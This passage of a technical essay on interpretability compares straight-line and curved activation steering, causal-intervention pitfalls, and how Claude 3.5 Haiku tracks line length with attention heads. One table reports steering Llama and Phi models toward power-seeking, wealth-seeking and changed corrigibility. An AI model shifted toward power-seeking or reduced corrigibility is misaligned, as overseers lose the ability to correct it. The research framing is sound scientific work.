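The frames are better evidence than this model's distance correlations, because they come from the trained decoder rather than from a calculation on the activations. But the radius problem is especially clear here, because the encoder ends in a normalisation step that fixes the length of its outputs, apart from any learned scaling. A straight line between two vectors of equal length passes through shorter ones, so linear steering gives the later layers inputs whose lengths probably did not occur in training. The rescaled path would remove this difference.

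### Moving a belief without widening it

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes on a quantity the model has to infer from its prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match the distribution that produced the list. They call the distribution implied by these probabilities the model's belief.

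The activations form one curve when the mean μ changes from 300 to 700 and the spread σ stays at 100. They form another, roughly at right angles to the first, when μ stays at 500 and σ changes from 20 to 200. The steering test can therefore also measure whether an intervention on the mean leaves the spread unchanged, as a good one should.

One experiment moved activations for a mean of 300 towards the centroid for 700. Along a straight path, the spread had grown well beyond 100 by the time the mean reached 500, but it stayed close to 100 along a spline through the centroids for intermediate means. An independent reproduction with the same model found the same difference.

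Sarfati and colleagues applied this intervention to the last layer. Only a normalisation step and the conversion to probabilities follow that layer, so the experiment tests how the output step turns activations into probabilities. It cannot show that later layers compute with the curve.

We can work out what that step should do in an ideal case. Ignoring normalisation, the softmax rule described earlier applies: at the midpoint, each number's probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its two end probabilities. For two exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a spread of 100, the exponents add up as

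−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (4 · 100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2 · 100²) + constant

This is a normal distribution with mean 500 and a spread of exactly 100, so the straight path would be perfect in the ideal case. Normalisation doesn't explain the extra spread, because it lengthens the shortened midpoint, which exaggerates the differences between scores and should make the distribution narrower. The extra spread more likely arises because the model's probabilities far from the mean are higher than those of a true normal distribution. Multiplying two such heavy-tailed distributions gives more weight to numbers near 300 and 700. If this is the cause, the straight path fails because of the details of the model's output distributions, not because of curvature itself.

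Sarfati and colleagues also tried to follow the curve with probes. They trained one linear probe for each of nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Adding the difference between the probe directions for 700 and 300 widened the spread, as the straight path between centroids had. Interpolating between the nine probes, so that the direction changed gradually, kept the spread near 100, but only while the mean was between about 300 and 500. Probes find directions that separate the means, but the activations need not move in those directions.

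Another of their experiments suggests that a wide spread can be natural. They gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched to a mean of 700 without warning. The mean of its predictions adjusted quickly, while the spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. A wide distribution is reasonable when the source has just changed. Linear steering produces outputs far from the curve for a constant spread, but they may be close to states that the model passes through when its input changes.

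### Stepping through neighbouring centroids

The centroid sweep by Bhalla and colleagues avoids two weaknesses of the weekday experiment. They intervened at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which leaves about twelve layers after the intervention, and for some quantities they measured words that depend on the value without naming it.

1. Take a template such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", vary the number, and record the activation of the last token.
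2. Run PCA and keep enough components to explain 90% of the variance.
3. Divide the range of values into 5 to 10 bins of equal width and find the centroid of each.
4. Place 5 to 10 points on the straight line between each centroid and the next.
5. For each point, take its difference from the overall mean and add this to the activation of a prompt from near the middle of the range.
6. Record the probabilities of words that fit different parts of the range.

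For temperature, the prompt continued with ", which is", and the words were "freezing", "cold", "chilly", "nice", "warm", "hot" and "burning". For age, the words were "young", "middle", "old" and "elderly". For colours, the template gave a hexadecimal code and the model had to name the colour. The probabilities changed smoothly and in a sensible order along the sweep.

In the temperature experiment, changing the represented number also changes how the model describes the weather. Describing the weather is closer to ordinary use of the value than repeating it is. The result supports the claim that the model uses a point on the curve as the value it represents.

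The sweep works even though it consists of short straight lines, so smooth bends are not necessary. On the circle of weekdays, a route along the sides of the heptagon stays at least 0.90 of the radius from the centre. It has almost the same effect as the arc and needs no spline. A researcher who wants to steer along a curve may therefore only need enough centroids in the right order.

Bhalla and colleagues don't describe comparing their sweep with a single straight path from one end of the range to the other. The sweep therefore shows that moving through neighbouring centroids works, but not how much worse a straight path would be. A straight path might work equally well for temperature and age, which they classify as lines.

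### Steering without a known order

Researchers know the order of weekdays and ages, but there is no obvious sequence of centroids between a model that seeks power and one that doesn't. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) developed a method that handles such cases using only examples of two classes.

The method uses polynomial kernel PCA, which is PCA on products of the activation's coordinates. For two coordinates, the simplest kernel is

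(x · y)² = x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂²

The right-hand side is the dot product of (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) and (y₁², √2y₁y₂, y₂²). The kernel therefore gives dot products in the larger space without computing coordinates there. A straight line in that space generally corresponds to a curve in the original activation space.

Raval and colleagues map the activations of both classes into the leading kernel components and find the direction from one class average to the other. At each generated token, they map the current activation, move it a chosen distance in that direction, and map it back. The return step is only approximate because most points in the larger space don't correspond exactly to any activation. Finally, they add back the part of the original activation that the mapping lost.

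They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, with 8,000 to 10,000 generated conversations per attribute. For the first four attributes in the table, the model chose between two answers, and the figures are increases in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. For the other four, another language model rated free text, and the figures are increases in its score out of 100. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction.

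| Attribute | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Corrigible | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |

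The results in the table are mixed, although Raval and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Curveball steering did better in seven of the eight comparisons based on choices. In free text it did better in three, equally well in one and worse in four, including a large loss on rudeness in Llama. The linear results for Phi are under 3 points for all four choices, so the baseline may have been weak in that model.

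The scores measure how far the behaviour moved, not whether the outputs stayed natural. A method could score highly by pushing the model to an extreme it never reaches by itself, so the results are not directly comparable to the energies for weekdays and ages.

The evidence that these attributes lie on curved surfaces is also limited. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders that compress the activations into a small latent space. They divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance in the latent space, and took ratios far from 1 as a sign of curvature. But the two distances use different units, so the ratio is informative only if their scales match. If the decoder stretched a flat latent space to twice its size, the ratio would be 2 everywhere, even though the surface has no curvature.

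Their experiments on artificial data do control the curvature. They placed two classes on patches of a sphere with radius 10/κ and varied κ from 0.1 to 20. Linear steering did about as well as Curveball steering on nearly flat patches and much worse when κ was above about 8. At κ = 20 the sphere's radius is 0.5, but the longest steps were 20 units. A straight step that long overshoots the whole sphere, so part of the difference comes from steps that were too long for the data.

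In Llama, different clusters of activations needed different steering directions, and Curveball steering adjusted its direction and step size to the starting point. This adjustment could explain its better results, but it would also help if the activations formed separate clusters with no continuous curve between them. A baseline with one linear direction for each cluster would help distinguish these two possibilities.

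### Whether unusual activations are enough to explain the failures

A straight path may fail because later layers depend on the position along the curve, or because it produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. Grant, Han and colleagues studied the second possibility for interventions in general (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

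They give a simple example in which patching combines two natural activations into one outside the natural range. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. Take the first coordinate from a point at (r, 0) and the second from a point at (0, r), measured from the centre. The patched activation is (r, r), which is √2 · r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. They prove that the same problem arises for nearly every shape when enough pairs are patched.

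In measurements on trained models, three common methods produced activations that were further from the natural distribution than natural samples are from each other. The methods were patching along the difference between two averages, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a trained subspace.

Grant and colleagues do not conclude that such experiments are invalid. Whether a change is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim. For a claim about behaviour, a change is harmless if it has no effect on later computation, for example because the next weight matrix maps it to zero. A change that activates normally inactive pathways is harmful, because those pathways may produce the expected answer by an unusual route or change behaviour in ways the experiment does not measure.

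The practical claim that curves are better routes for steering hardly depends on why the straight path fails, since a path that breaks the model is a bad route whatever the reason. But to show that the model computes with the curve, we need to know why the straight path fails, and we can't learn that by comparing only two routes.

The success of manifold steering is some evidence against general fragility, since it suggests that models can tolerate at least some activations they do not normally produce. No prompt in the weekday task produces an activation halfway between the Monday and Tuesday centroids, yet steering to that point gives close to natural output. Tiblias and colleagues likewise found that random noise in small random subspaces had no detectable effect, though in a smaller model and at its first layer.

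But points on the curve are also closer to real data. If the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday is 0.45 from the nearest day, while the point halfway along the chord is 0.81 from the nearest day. A model that became less reliable farther from familiar activations would therefore do better on the arc even if it didn't use the curve's shape.

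Moving activations off the curve in other directions could separate these explanations. The chord's midpoint is 0.78 inside the circle, so a researcher could move the arc's midpoint the same distance outwards, or at right angles to the plane. If moves in every direction did equal damage, unusual activations would be enough to explain it. If only the inward move did damage, the result would fit the seven linear detectors, whose scores fall near the centre.

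Some natural activations may also lie off the fitted curve. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped Llama 3.1 70B's activations on weekday sums by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. The groups formed a series of circles arranged somewhat like a curved cylinder. When they steered around the circles for the first three groups, the model's answers followed the order of the days but became less certain from one group to the next. Moving off one circle can therefore lead to natural activations for harder questions.

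The behavior manifold also leaves out other natural outputs. If a prompt makes Monday and Thursday equally likely, the model should give each about half the probability. That distribution is far from any point on the weekday loop, so the energy measure would count this sensible answer as unnatural. Recording activations for such prompts would show whether the activations ever fall near the middle of the loop without intervention, and what the model predicts when they do.

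## Working back from outputs to a path through activations

The steering experiments compared only two routes, which the researchers had chosen in advance, so they didn't show whether other routes would produce equally natural outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also worked in reverse. They chose the outputs first, searched for activations that produce them, and checked whether those activations lie near the fitted curve.

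### The search

The target is a path along the behavior manifold, the curve through the model's natural output distributions. From Thursday to Sunday, for example, Llama 3.1 8B should favour Thursday, then Friday, then Saturday, then Sunday. The search for a matching path at layer 28 has five steps:

1. Mark 20 evenly spaced target distributions between the start and end values.
2. Describe the activation path by 10 control points joined by a cubic spline. Each has 32 free coordinates, which are the first 32 of the 64 principal components used to fit the activation curve. The rest of the activation keeps the value it has on the prompt.
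3. Place the control points on the straight line between the two centroids.
4. Write the path's 20 activations into 16 prompts whose correct answer is the start value, and measure the squared Hellinger distance between each output and its target.
5. Adjust all 320 coordinates to reduce the total, using L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses successive gradients to estimate how the loss bends and picks its steps accordingly.

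Wurgaft and colleagues then compared the recovered path with the manifold-steering path between the same values. If aₜ is a point on the recovered path, bₜ is the closest point to it on the manifold-steering path, and ā is the average of all the aₜ, the score is

R² = 1 − Σ‖aₜ − bₜ‖² / Σ‖aₜ − ā‖²

A path that lies exactly on the curve scores 1. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap the search closed between the straight line's score and 1.

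| Quantity | R² of recovered path | R² of straight line | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.07 | 60% |
| Months | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 63% |
| Letters | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 71% |
| Ages | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 30% |

All four differences are statistically significant. The straight line scores well above zero because its ends lie on the curve and short lines stay close to the curve. If the seven days lay on a perfect circle, straight lines would average about 0.64, so the 0.42 for weekdays suggests that the real loop bends more than a circle.

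The score is lenient in two ways. It uses the closest point on the curve, so it doesn't penalize a path that lingers or doubles back. Wurgaft and colleagues also projected both paths onto the directions that account for 99% of the curve's variance, so detours in other directions don't affect the score.

### What the reverse test adds

Forward steering shows that the curve is one route to natural outputs. The reverse search started from the straight line and moved towards the curve, although nothing in its loss referred to the curve. So within the space it searched, the activations that produce natural outputs tend to lie near the curve.

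The search could change only 32 dimensions of Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space, which the researchers chose because natural activations for the task vary most along them. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the other two paths use all 64 components, so the search was less able to match the curve exactly. But the restriction also excludes nearly all of the space where a different solution could be. Repeating the search in the full space, or in random subspaces, would show whether other paths exist.

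For months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty to keep the search out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut", which implies that very long activations can also produce the target outputs. The penalty keeps each activation's length near a value interpolated between the lengths of the two endpoints. Straight paths dip below that length, so the penalty also pushes the path outwards, which on a circle means towards the curve. The penalty can't fully explain why the path moves towards the curve, because the weekday search had no penalty and closed a similar share of the gap.

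The target also contains the order of the days. A path that must produce Friday and then Saturday will probably pass near the centroids for Friday and Saturday, whatever mechanism reads them. In the earlier example of seven linear detectors, the scores for the days determine both the radius and the angle of the activation. The search would therefore recover the arc exactly, even though that model has no mechanism that follows it.

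Wurgaft and colleagues don't explain why ages fit worse, but two details of the set-up could contribute. One of their plotted paths runs from age 36 to age 91, so its 10 control points are about six years apart, too far apart to follow any bend that repeats every ten years, as the circles for numbers repeat every ten. The length penalty was also twice as strong for ages as for months and letters.

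In the video model of a car on a hill, the recovered paths were on average 0.29 from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. This success was almost guaranteed, because the "output" there is calculated from an activation's distances to 128 points on the curve, and that many distances determine a position in 64 dimensions. In a more informative variation, the target was the shortest route between two output distributions instead of the route along the behavior manifold, and the recovered path left the activation curve.

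### Three definitions of length

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the straight path, the fitted curve and the recovered path as shortest paths under three definitions of length. Each definition assigns a squared length to a small step Δ from an activation h, and the length of a path is the sum over its steps:

- Flat: ‖Δ‖²
- Density-based: ‖Δ‖² / (α · density(h) + β)
- Output-based: (change in the output)² + ε‖Δ‖²

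The flat definition gives a step the same length everywhere, so the shortest path is a straight line. The density-based definition makes steps shorter where natural activations are common, so a detour through a crowded region can be shorter than a direct route through an empty one. The constants α and β set the size of this effect.

The output-based definition measures a step by how far it moves the output. The squared length of a small step Δ in the activations is ΔᵀJᵀgJΔ + ε‖Δ‖², where J is the matrix that turns a small change in the activation into a change in the output, g measures distances between outputs, and ε is a small constant. Mathematicians call the first term a pullback because it carries distances from the output back to the activations. With seven weekdays and one "other" category, the probabilities can change in at most seven independent ways. For a given prompt, at least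 4,089 independent directions therefore have no immediate effect on these outputs, and their length comes only from the ε term.

Wurgaft and colleagues steered along a spline and did not compute shortest paths under the density-based definition, which may differ from the spline. On a weekday circle of radius 1, the route from Monday to Thursday in straight hops through Tuesday and Wednesday has a length of 2.60, while the direct line has a length of 1.95. If the activations form seven tight clusters with nothing between them, as Engels and colleagues found in other models, both routes mostly cross empty space, so the direct line is also shorter under the density-based definition. The curve is the shortest path under that definition only if natural activations fill enough of the gaps.

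The output-based definition has a similar complication. The shortest path between two output distributions blends one directly into the other, and its Hellinger length is at most π/(2√2), or about 1.11. In the earlier example with sharply peaked weekday distributions, the path from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday has a length of at least 2.28. The shortest path would therefore skip Tuesday and Wednesday, unless the researcher measures distance only along the behavior manifold, as Wurgaft and colleagues do.

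### Learning the output-based metric from examples

Fitting a spline requires labelled centroids, their order and a choice of ends. In May 2026, Oozeer and colleagues proposed a method that defines its geometry without any of these, though it does require a list of the possible answers, such as the seven weekday tokens.

1. Collect about 1,000 activations per task at layer 28, with the model's output probabilities for each. The weekday set has 49 questions in 21 wordings each.
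2. Train an autoencoder on the full activations. Its encoder compresses each activation to one number per possible answer, so that the straight-line distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the two outputs.
3. Use the encoder in place of the rest of the model to measure how much a small step changes the output.
4. Place 50 steps on the straight line between two activations, and move the steps in between with L-BFGS until the path is as short as possible under this measure.

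They tested it on the same four quantities that Wurgaft and colleagues used, mainly in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with centroids as endpoints. The table gives the average energy, which is low when outputs stay close to the behavior manifold.

| Quantity | Learned metric | Spline | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.009 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Months | 0.046 | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| Letters | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
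| Ages | 0.531 | 0.208 | 0.188 |

The learned metric gave much more natural outputs for weekdays and months, while both baselines did better for letters and ages. But Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because their method replaced the whole activation, whereas the baselines replaced only 64 principal components and left the rest of the prompt's activation in place.

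Every path ends at the target centroid, so the route can't affect the output there. Yet at that point the target weekday received 20% of the probability with the learned metric and only 5% with either baseline. In 22 runs with autoencoders trained within the 64 components, some of them on the same output distances, the energy stayed within 0.001 of the straight line's. The low energy for weekdays may therefore come more from replacing the whole activation than from the shape of the path.

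For weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also calculated the output-based metric exactly, by differentiating through the last three layers. The resulting paths differed from the learned ones by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, which they take as evidence that the encoder is a faithful substitute. But both searches start from the straight line, so the paths would also agree this closely if neither search moved far from it. Comparing the paths with a straight line through the full 4,096 dimensions would distinguish these cases, and the researchers list this control as a next step.

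One suggested explanation for the ages result is that the encoder's geometry differs more from the model's as the number of answers grows. The result could also come from how length is defined, because a method that minimises the distance travelled by the output should skip the ages between the start and the end. The outputs travelled an average Hellinger length of 1.10, almost exactly the shortest possible distance between two distributions with no answers in common. They passed through only 14% of the ages in between, compared with 95% for the spline.

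The two baselines also barely differ from each other, although Wurgaft and colleagues found that straight lines had 2.6 to 3 times the energy of splines. The weekday result is weak evidence, because the model's top answer was a weekday at under 5% of the steps on either baseline route. With 21 wordings, the part of the activation outside the 64 components probably still carried the prompt's original answer. But for months, both baselines always made the target month the top answer by the end of the path, and the spline's energy was still slightly higher than the straight line's. The advantage of steering along a spline therefore depends on the prompts, on how much of the activation the researcher replaces, or both.

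### The objection from flexible maps

A curve maps activations to values nonlinearly, and a researcher with enough freedom to choose such maps could find almost anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) made this precise for a common test of whether a network follows a hypothesised algorithm. In this test, the researcher chooses an invertible function that converts each activation into new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. If the network follows the algorithm, swapping those coordinates between two inputs and converting back should change the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

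They proved that if the function can be anything, every algorithm passes this test on every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output, and that some technical conditions hold. The researcher's function can then do the computation instead of the network, by identifying the input from the activation, computing the algorithm's answer, and selecting an activation that makes the network give that answer.

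Experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models, showed that such functions can be learned. The task was to complete sentences that introduce two people by name and end with one giving something to the other. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible enough function, even models with random weights passed the test almost perfectly. Linear functions came close only on the fully trained model. The flexible functions had partly memorised their training examples, and they failed on test sentences with names absent from those examples.

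Wurgaft and colleagues reply that fitting a manifold to naturally occurring activations "provides a constraint that helps rule out degenerate solutions", but they do not test how much the constraint excludes. They propose positions along such manifolds as the right units for causal analysis.

The reply does answer the construction in the proof. The averages of recorded activations determine the spline before any intervention, and nobody adjusts it to improve the outputs, so it cannot store answers. An easy control would be to repeat the steering in an untrained Llama, which would also have seven centroids with a spline through them but should not produce weekdays in order.

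Much of the evidence for curves doesn't require a flexible map. For example, overwriting a point on the weekday circle changes coordinates in a plane, which is a linear intervention. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. The objection mainly applies to the stronger claim that the causal variable is the position along the curve.

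The reply is weaker for that claim because natural activations determine the spline only at the centroids. A spline through the weekdays in a scrambled order would pass through the same seven averages. The reverse search is also open to the objection, since it does adjust activations to produce chosen outputs. The main safeguard is that the search is limited to 32 dimensions.

Grant and colleagues tried a partial remedy, which was to keep interventions close to natural activations. They added a penalty for unnatural patched activations while training a linear map for a 7-billion-parameter model. The patched activations moved closer to natural ones, and the interventions still changed the model's answers as accurately as before.

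But even a linear map can produce a misleading intervention from natural parts. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male (−2) or female (+2) and has no effect on anything. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (+1). Patching "man" to "woman" along a direction midway between the two adds 2 to both values, so the verb changes from "is" to "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb, although it never does. In trained models, they found such features for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

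This differs from the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, in which the patch activates a direction that is normally inactive. Here the model uses the verb direction on ordinary sentences, so requiring each direction to be natural would not exclude it.

A related problem could affect curves, although nobody trains a spline to combine directions. At layer 28, the difference between the Monday and Thursday centroids probably includes directions that simply raise the probability of "Thursday". Steering shifts the activation along these directions as well as around the loop, so it could succeed even if later layers ignored the loop.

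The failure on unseen names suggests a stricter test of the spline, similar to the one Kantamneni and Tegmark used for their number helix. A researcher could fit the loop for months to eleven centroids, leaving out August, and then steer to the point where August should be. If the model then answered "August", the loop would have correctly predicted the position of a month that was not used to fit it. Wurgaft and colleagues fit their splines through every centroid, so their results do not include such a prediction.

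## Tracing in the weights how later layers use the shape

The interventions so far changed an activation and measured the output, without examining the layers in between. A more demanding approach is to find the components that read the curve and work out from their weights whether they depend on its shape. Gurnee and colleagues did this for line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Attention heads and their matrices

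Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits the work of a head into two parts, each with its own pair of weight matrices.

The query-key part determines where the head attends. If x is the activation at the current token and y is the activation at an earlier one, the head computes a query W_Q x and a key W_K y, and takes their dot product:

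score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y

A softmax turns the scores for all the available tokens into attention weights that add up to 1.

The output-value part determines what the head copies. It multiplies each token's activation by W_V and then by W_O, weights the results by attention, and adds them to the residual stream at the current token. The heads in a layer work independently, so their outputs add up. Queries and keys are short vectors, often with 64 or 128 numbers, so each head uses only a small part of an activation.

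Gurnee and colleagues used an attribution graph to find the heads that matter for line breaking. An attribution graph shows how the dictionary features on one prompt raise or lower one another and the output. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had extended this tool to attention scores in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If each activation is a sum of dictionary features, multiplying out the score gives one term for each pair of a query-token feature and a key-token feature. In the line-breaking graph, the strongest query feature responded to counts of 35 to 50 characters, and the strongest key feature responded to a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. This suggested that some heads directly compare the character count with the length of the previous line.

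### Sliding one curve onto another

The character count is available at every token, but the model represents the line width on the newline tokens, as the length of the line that has just ended. Each quantity has its own curve. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for each quantity. To compare the curves before and after one attention head's matrices, they multiplied the count probes' weight vectors by W_Q and the width probes' weight vectors by W_K.

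In the residual stream, the probe for a count of i was most similar to the probe for a width of i, but the highest cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After the head's matrices transformed the probes, the highest similarity was close to 1, and the best match for each count was a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous newline most strongly when the count is a little below the width, near the end of the line. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Gurnee and colleagues call heads with this pattern "boundary heads."

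A small example puts numbers on the earlier argument for rotating a curve. Give each character 2 degrees of a circle, so that count i is at (cos 2i°, sin 2i°) and width k is at (cos 2k°, sin 2k°). To respond most strongly when five characters remain, a head can leave the width where it is and turn the count forward by 10 degrees, by multiplying it by this matrix:

| | |
|---|---|
| cos 10° | −sin 10° |
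| sin 10° | cos 10° |

A count of 45 starts at (0, 1) and moves to (−0.17, 0.98), the point for a width of 50. The table compares the score, cos(2(k − i − 5)°), with the product i times k, which a head would get if the count and width were each represented as a single number on a line.

| Count | Width | Characters remaining | Score on the circle | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 0.77 | 1,250 |
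| 45 | 50 | 5 | 1.00 | 2,250 |
| 45 | 100 | 55 | −0.17 | 4,500 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 1.00 | 9,500 |

The score on the circle is highest when 5 characters remain, whatever the width, but the score on the line is twice as high with 55 characters remaining in a wide text as with 5 remaining in a narrow one.

But a line can still work if the activations also have a constant component. The head can then form the query (i, 1) and the key (1, −k), whose dot product, i − k, is −5 whenever five characters remain, whatever the width. This dot product has no peak, but a head could still apply a threshold to it. So the example explains why a rotation is useful but doesn't prove that a model needs one. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one comes from the measured weights.

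Those weights also depend on the shape of the curve, unlike the seven weekday detectors described earlier, which could recognise seven points in almost any arrangement. A single matrix that moves a hundred points along a curve by the same offset has only 36 entries in six dimensions, but it has to satisfy hundreds of conditions at once. If the same points were in a scrambled order, no matrix would come close to doing this. The near-perfect match across widths from 40 to 150 is therefore good evidence that the head relies on how the points are arranged.

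The comparison simplifies the head by using probe vectors in place of activations and leaving out normalisation. Kamath and colleagues note that many models also adjust queries and keys according to the tokens' positions, which the two matrices alone do not capture. Attention also depends on more than this score, because the softmax weighs each token's score against the others. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also measured attention on real text and found that it peaked near the end of the line, as expected from the weights.

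### Several heads and a plane of characters remaining

The output of a single boundary head is not enough to determine exactly how many characters remain. The head's attention to the newline rises as the end of the line approaches and then falls again, so two different distances can produce the same attention. In one head that Gurnee and colleagues examined, the output was similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining.

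A head's output is also close to one-dimensional. If a share a of its attention goes to the newline and the rest goes elsewhere, its output is roughly

a · v₁ + (1 − a) · v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are what it copies from the two places. As a changes, this point moves back and forth along a straight line.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, usually in sets of about three within a layer. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the first head's output changed most at 0–10 and 15–20 characters remaining, the second's at 10–20 and the third's at 5–15. Each output was nearly a straight line, but their sum was a curve with evenly spaced points, so every distance had its own position. Two principal components held 92% of the variance in this representation of characters remaining. After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there must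 be others, because one head could not produce the bend in the output.

They then tested the plane of these two components with the same interventions as the character count. Removing the plane had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a newline. For the substitution, they reused the prompt that ends in "also called", which has 8 characters left on its line. The expected ending, "aluminum", needs 10, including the space before it and the full stop after it. They subtracted the average activation for the true number of characters remaining and added the average for another number, which changed how strongly the model predicted a newline.

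The earlier interventions tested the curve that the heads read, and these test the curve that they produce. Neither set changes the rotation between the two curves. A direct test would rotate the queries of all the boundary heads forward by an extra five characters. If later layers read the result as expected, the model should break its lines about five characters early. Gurnee and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

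### A flat boundary for the newline

To place a line break, the model needs both the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word. The boundary features, about a third of the way through the model, do not depend on the word's length, but later features combine it with the remaining space. The most influential feature in the "aluminum" graph raises the probability of a newline when the next word would not fit. Its two strongest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature for saying "aluminum". Other features lower the probability of a newline when the word would just fit.

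To see how the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next token, Gurnee and colleagues took activations about 90% of the way through its layers. They averaged these activations by each quantity separately, for values from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and bent only moderately.

This layout lets a straight line separate words that fit from words that don't. With i on one axis and j on the other, that line is i = j, because a word fits if i is at least j. "Aluminum" doesn't fit, with 8 characters remaining and 9 needed, but a word with those numbers reversed would. If the model added both numbers along the same direction, both cases would give 17 and it could not tell them apart.

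In the real model, the boundary is a flat plane within three principal components. Gurnee and colleagues fitted it to the averages, then used it to predict newlines in actual text, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. This means a position just before a newline scored higher than another position 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They labelled each position with the word that actually followed, so some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

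The score shows that the information is present in a convenient form, but the paper reports no intervention on this boundary. This step also doesn't depend on curvature, because two perpendicular straight lines would separate the cases as well as two gentle curves. The model uses the curvature only in the earlier comparison.

They also considered a more thorough mechanism, in which the model would take the probability of every word too long to fit on the line and add it to the newline's. To check, they compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions on the same text without line breaks. The two distributions were quite different, so the model does not seem to work this way.

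### How the heads build the curve

The input to a language model contains no character counts, so the model has to compute them from the lengths of the tokens. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, each token's embedding already encodes its length. When the researchers averaged the embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages formed a rough circle in the first two principal components and oscillated along the third. These three components captured 70% of the variance.

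Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple counter that needs only one attention head. At the start of a line, the head gives all its attention to the last newline, which adds nothing to the head's output. Each later token receives a fixed share α of the attention and adds a vector in one fixed direction, with a length proportional to the token's number of characters. After n characters, the output is α · n along that direction. The output therefore follows a straight ray, and the counter stops working after 1/α tokens, or 20 tokens if α is 5%.

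The real heads in layer 0, the model's first layer, also start by attending to the newline, but each gives only a rough estimate. One head attends to it for about the first four tokens of a line, writing along the directions for counts of 5 to 20 and against those for 30 to 80. After about eight tokens, it no longer attends to the newline, and its default estimate is 40 characters. It lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are shorter than four characters and raises it if they have five or more. Between about four and eight tokens, it blends the two outputs.

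Other heads make this switch at different distances from the newline. Each head's output lies roughly along a ray, but the sum of their outputs follows a bent path. Suppose one head's output grows from 0 to 1 along a horizontal axis over the first four tokens and then stays there, while a second head's output grows from 0 to 1 along a vertical axis over the next four. The sum moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). With more heads and overlapping ranges, the path becomes a smooth curve.

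To measure how much of the count these heads supply, the researchers projected their summed output onto the 150 count probes and took the best match as the estimate. Five heads in layer 0 gave an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers gave 0.97. The layer-1 heads take the rough curve from layer 0 and the token lengths as input, so their outputs are already curved, and they make the estimate more precise.

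This account of how the count arises is incomplete because it leaves out the MLPs. Starting with the attention heads is still justified, since Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affects the count representation four times as much as the MLPs do.

### Distracting the heads with "@@"

If these heads do the counting, text that diverts their attention should disturb the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such text by examining what the heads do outside ordinary prose. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one instead attended to the string "@@" in git diffs (listings of changes to code). The "@@" marks a place where it might make sense to restart the count.

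Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line made the heads attend to "@@" as well as to the previous newline. This disrupted the model's newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt.

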